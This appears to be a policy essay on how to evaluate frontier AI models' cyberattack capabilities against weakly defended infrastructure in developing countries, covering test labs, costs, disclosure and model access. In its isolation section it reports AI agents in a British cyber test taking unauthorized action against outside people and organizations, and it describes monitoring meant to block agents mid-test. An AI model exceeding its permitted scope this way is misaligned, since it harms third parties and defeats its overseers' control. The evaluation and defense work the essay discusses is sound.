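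They also recommend tiered testing, in which a cheap model handles the routine work and an expensive one is used only for the hard cases. Suppose a team has 200 tasks, and an attempt costs $5 on a small model and $200 on a frontier model. Running everything on the frontier model would cost $40,000. If the team tries all 200 tasks on the small model first and it solves 80, the team could assume the frontier model can solve those too and pay to run it only on the other 120, for a total of $25,000. The team should check that assumption on a few tasks, since newer models sometimes do worse than older ones on specialized material.

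Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project needing 50 million tokens costs up to $6,000 a month. But at the price they give, $10 per million output tokens, 50 million tokens cost $500, so $6,000 looks more like the yearly cost. Running a large open model on the team's own computers avoids these fees but requires a cluster that costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, even refurbished. At $500 a month, a team could pay fees for almost seven years before spending $40,000. Ireri and colleagues also suggest that teams apply for research grants from AI companies, share computers, and publish their methods and findings so others don't have to repeat the work.

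Local tests also take time to develop. Dias's 2026 report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, describes how researchers in India adapted an existing test of social bias. Before their first experiment, they had to check every question template by hand, have people review the templates for local relevance, translate them into seven languages, verify the translations and devise new measures. Ireri and colleagues warn that a very local test may be more accurate but arrive too late to affect a model's release.

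Dias draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and recommends that governments choose what to assess from a national list of AI risks, pick methods that suit local conditions, build skills and funding, set criteria, and cooperate with other countries. The advice is mostly about AI systems that a country uses itself, such as a chatbot for public services. But the first recommendation also applies well to cyberattacks, because a national risk list in Kenya would almost certainly include mobile money, regardless of what AI developers in California choose to test.

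Many of the practitioners Dias interviewed saw a lack of computing power as a major obstacle, but for cyber tests, getting permission may be a bigger one. A team in Nairobi can use a frontier model over the internet, but the public version may refuse to attack even a simulated network, or pass the request to a weaker model. The team would then be measuring the safeguards rather than the model's abilities. AISI avoids this problem because developers trust it to test models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Ireri and colleagues ask developers to offer African researchers grants, model access and mentoring, but ordinary model access wouldn't be enough for cyber tests.

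### Real equipment in closed laboratories

PLCBench, which connected four real controllers to simulated processes, shows that researchers can test real equipment without endangering a real plant. The main drawback is the time required. Its 240 runs lasted up to an hour each, or up to 60 hours per controller. Ruling out a success rate above 1% for one model on one controller would take 299 straight failures, or up to twelve and a half days of continuous running.

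An engineering school could run such a laboratory with a local utility. When the utility retires a controller, it could give the school the device and a copy of its program, with passwords and other sensitive details removed. PLCBench lacked an old controller like this, with the undocumented changes that engineers have made over the years. The school would also need spares, because a test can destroy the hardware.

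A laboratory for phone signaling would be harder to set up and staff, and its most plausible host is an equipment maker or a large phone company. A test in either kind of laboratory would show whether a model can handle the real equipment, but not whether anyone at a working utility or phone company would notice the attack.

### Private tests with operators and regulators

Aldasoro and colleagues suggest encouraging operators of systemically important infrastructure to take part in testing new AI models in advance. A wallet company could let evaluators run a model against a copy of its real platform filled with invented customers. This would be the most realistic test of the platform, and the people who could fix a weakness would learn of it immediately. A central bank could arrange such a test for a national payment switch, and the results would be relevant to every institution that uses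 the switch.

The main requirements would be time from engineers who already have too much to do and legal agreements about who sees the results. The copy would also have to be ready before the model is. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026), the US government asked developers in a June executive order to voluntarily let American agencies test models for 30 days before release. A payment company that started building its copy on the first day of that period would probably not finish before it ended.

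Private tests can also mislead. If a company expects a fine for a bad result, it may offer an unusually well-defended copy of its system. A regulator could reduce this temptation by promising to respond to a bad result with a repair deadline instead of a penalty. Companies that volunteer are also likely to be better run, so their results may look better than those of the industry as a whole.

### Expert judgment where no test exists

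Some systems will not have a test soon. For these, Ireri and colleagues recommend asking each expert for a probability and giving more weight to those who did well on practice questions with known answers. AI specialists would estimate what a model can do, and local engineers and officials would estimate what would happen if someone used it against their systems.

Suppose three specialists estimate a model's chance of successfully attacking a type of payment system at 10%, 30% and 60%. The plain average is 33%. If their estimates are weighted 50%, 30% and 20% based on their past accuracy, the average is 26%. The wide disagreement may matter more than either average, because it suggests that people would learn a lot from a test.

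A small research institute could collect expert estimates in a few days, offline if necessary. But experts may be poor judges even of systems they know, as Irregular's difficulty predictions suggest. Their estimates are therefore more useful for choosing what to test next than for replacing the tests.

### Kenya and the evaluation network

Countries could share this work. Chatham House describes a loose network through which the EU, the UK, Japan, Kenya and others share information about AI risks. Kenya, the home of M-Pesa, would be well placed to design a test for payment systems. Another member could supply the computing power and access to models with their safeguards off. The UK and the US have already carried out a joint assessment of Kimi K3.

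Kenya's membership doesn't show that it has run or helped design a cyber test. One African member also can't represent the users of payment systems in Bangladesh or phone networks in Bolivia, and Dias lists weak representation in international forums among the main problems for developing countries. Chatham House advises strengthening the network for emergencies, so that members can warn one another about threats and support response teams across borders. It notes that the network was not built for political action.

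### What to publish

A public benchmark for weakly defended systems could give attackers a list of weaknesses to look for. AI developers could also train models on its tasks, deliberately or by accident, which might make the models better at real attacks. Browser benchmarks carry both risks too, but browser flaws don't last as long. If a company fixes a browser flaw within 30 days, an evaluator who waits 90 days to publish gives attackers little help. But a utility might keep the same controller for another ten years, which is longer than an evaluator could practically wait.

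Secrecy is risky too. Outside researchers found the faulty setting behind GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% because they could rerun the test. If the same mistake happened in a private test, a central bank might find the low score reassuring. A phone company also can't repair a weakness that nobody tells it about. Aldasoro and colleagues give an economic reason to expect too little sharing. When many institutions use the same software, a firm that finds and reports a flaw pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. They favor coordinated scanning and information sharing, with legal protection for those who share.

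A sensible compromise would be to publish the type of system, the number of attempts and the success rate, but keep the tasks private. The evaluator could tell the affected operators about specific flaws and let an independent reviewer rerun a sample of the tests. An invented payment platform is safer to publish than a copy of a real one, because nobody's money depends on it. But models could learn general techniques from it, so it still needs a review before release.

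### Keeping the tests isolated

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, AI agents in a British cyber test took unauthorized action against people and organizations outside the test. AISI has since decided that its evaluators must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task and to limit in advance what it could affect.

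These precautions matter more for fragile systems than for ordinary ones. A replica of a phone network or a payment switch should have no connection to the real one, and the laboratory can copy any software the agent needs onto the isolated network beforehand. A laboratory with little money might be tempted to borrow an operator's live connection instead of building a second network, but it shouldn't run the test if it can't afford proper isolation.

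### Whether defense should come first

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the AI-assisted campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and exposed services. Utilities can identify many basic fixes, such as changing default passwords, without an AI benchmark. If basic security would have stopped most of these attacks, a country with little money should arguably pay for patching and monitoring before it pays for new AI evaluations.

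The amount of patching needed is also growing. Aldasoro and colleagues count about seven new critical flaws a day in a public catalog of software weaknesses from 2018 to 2021, ten a day from 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 a day from April to mid-May 2026. They caution that the catalog also grows because there is more software and more people are looking for flaws. Monthly security fixes for Firefox rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

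The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has given similar advice. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors to ask for stronger resilience, according to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats to global financial system*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that the FSB wants firms to get better at managing vulnerabilities, responding to attacks and recovering from them.

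Preparing for outages helps whichever part of a payment system fails. Offline payment is one such preparation, but in a survey of 25 central banks, 92% said that ways to pay offline were unavailable or limited (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). Bank capital, whose median ratio at 1,415 banks in emerging and developing economies was 18.2% in 2024 according to The New Statesman, can't replace this preparation because it absorbs a bank's losses and doesn't help a trader whose wallet has stopped working.

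Still, patching has limits. No software update can fix SS7's lack of sender authentication, and manufacturers may no longer issue updates for old controllers. Hasty patches can also cause outages. In *(Don't Let Them Be) Too Small To Save*, an essay on AI attacks and financial services for the poor, Ogden (2026) writes that botched repairs caused many of the recent outages in rich countries.

A test is worth its price if it could change what an operator does. Suppose a wallet company can afford only one improvement, either better monitoring of its office network or stricter checks on its links to banks. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the office network is the greater weakness. Fixing the greater weakness would prevent $1 million in expected losses, and fixing the lesser one would prevent $200,000. If the company simply fixes the office network, it prevents

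0.7 × $1 million + 0.3 × $200,000 = $760,000

on average. A perfect test would raise this to $1 million, so the company should pay up to $240,000 for one. If it were already 95% sure about the office network, the test would be worth only $40,000. A company with many obvious problems is closer to the second case, because it already knows what to fix first.

Spending on evaluations also doesn't always compete with spending on defense. AI developers and rich governments pay for most evaluations, while a utility or a phone company pays for its own repairs. If Anthropic decided not to test controllers, it wouldn't send the money to a water utility in Malawi. It therefore makes sense for developers to fund new tests and for most operators in poorer countries to spend on defense first. Private tests make sense for the few systems, such as a national switch, whose failure would affect everyone.

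### Who can use the strongest models

Defenders can use frontier models to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. The first safeguard Aldasoro and colleagues propose is cooperation within each country so that defenders get these models before attackers. Access has been very unequal. According to Chatham House, Mythos Preview was available in early June 2026 to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organizations that Anthropic had not named. The US government and AISI also had access, and Anthropic had offered it to the EU. OpenAI offered its own restricted cyber model to the European Commission and to defenders it had verified.

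None of the recipients that Chatham House names is in a poorer country. Some of the unnamed organizations could be, and a Ghanaian bank could in principle pass OpenAI's checks. Access may also have widened since June. But a bank with an ordinary account gets much less help than one with access to a restricted model, because of the safeguards on the public Claude Fable.

Access can also disappear. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning.

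One alternative is a model with freely downloadable weights, which nobody can switch off from abroad but which performs worse. On "The Last Ones", the open model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It took full control in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Those results date from July, so the gap may have changed. Attackers can download the same model, but defenders have an advantage because they can give it the source code of the systems they are protecting.

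Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining such models with negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional capability, training and basic security. Regional cooperation seems especially useful for small institutions. A lender with no programmers can't do much with a list of 300 possible flaws, but a shared team could check software that many lenders use and help them all install the fixes. Chatham House advises "middle powers", countries with some influence but no frontier AI developer, to negotiate with AI companies as a group. It also suggests emergency communication channels through countries such as Switzerland and Singapore. Low-income countries have less to bargain with, so they would probably gain more from joining a group.

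### Has there been almost no response?

Ogden argues that the response to AI cyber threats in low- and middle-income countries has been "materially indistinguishable from zero." Ogden says this matters because nearly four in five adults worldwide now have a formal financial account, and small lenders hold accounts at larger institutions, so problems at one can spread to others. Most discussion in the field has been about scams against individual customers, even though whole systems are at risk.

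Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Ghana limited withdrawals and set up a task force after the November attacks, and an editorial on allAfrica praised the central bank for working with the Cyber Security Authority and the banks. The World Bank has supported new national response teams in several poorer countries. In April, FinDev Gateway (2026), a website on financial inclusion, published a guide to the new threat for small banks, microfinance lenders and mobile-money operators.

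But Ogden's word "materially" makes this a claim about size, and these examples answer it only weakly. Ghana acted after the attacks had begun. Much of the World Bank's support predates the latest models, and a guide doesn't pay for a security team. The concern that small institutions will be left out is also not limited to Ghana. Financial Access Initiative's *Financial inclusion's efficiency is now exposure* recounts that US officials called in the heads of the country's twenty largest banks to discuss frontier AI, which led the organizers of a June webinar to ask when small lenders and regulators in developing countries would have similar meetings.

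Ogden is probably right that the response, though not zero, is far too small. A proper check would compare what governments and funders spent on cyber defense in poorer countries before and after the spring of 2026. The general funding trend is discouraging, with official aid budgets falling and the Gates Foundation, long a reliable supporter of financial inclusion, winding down its work, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Financial Inclusion*.
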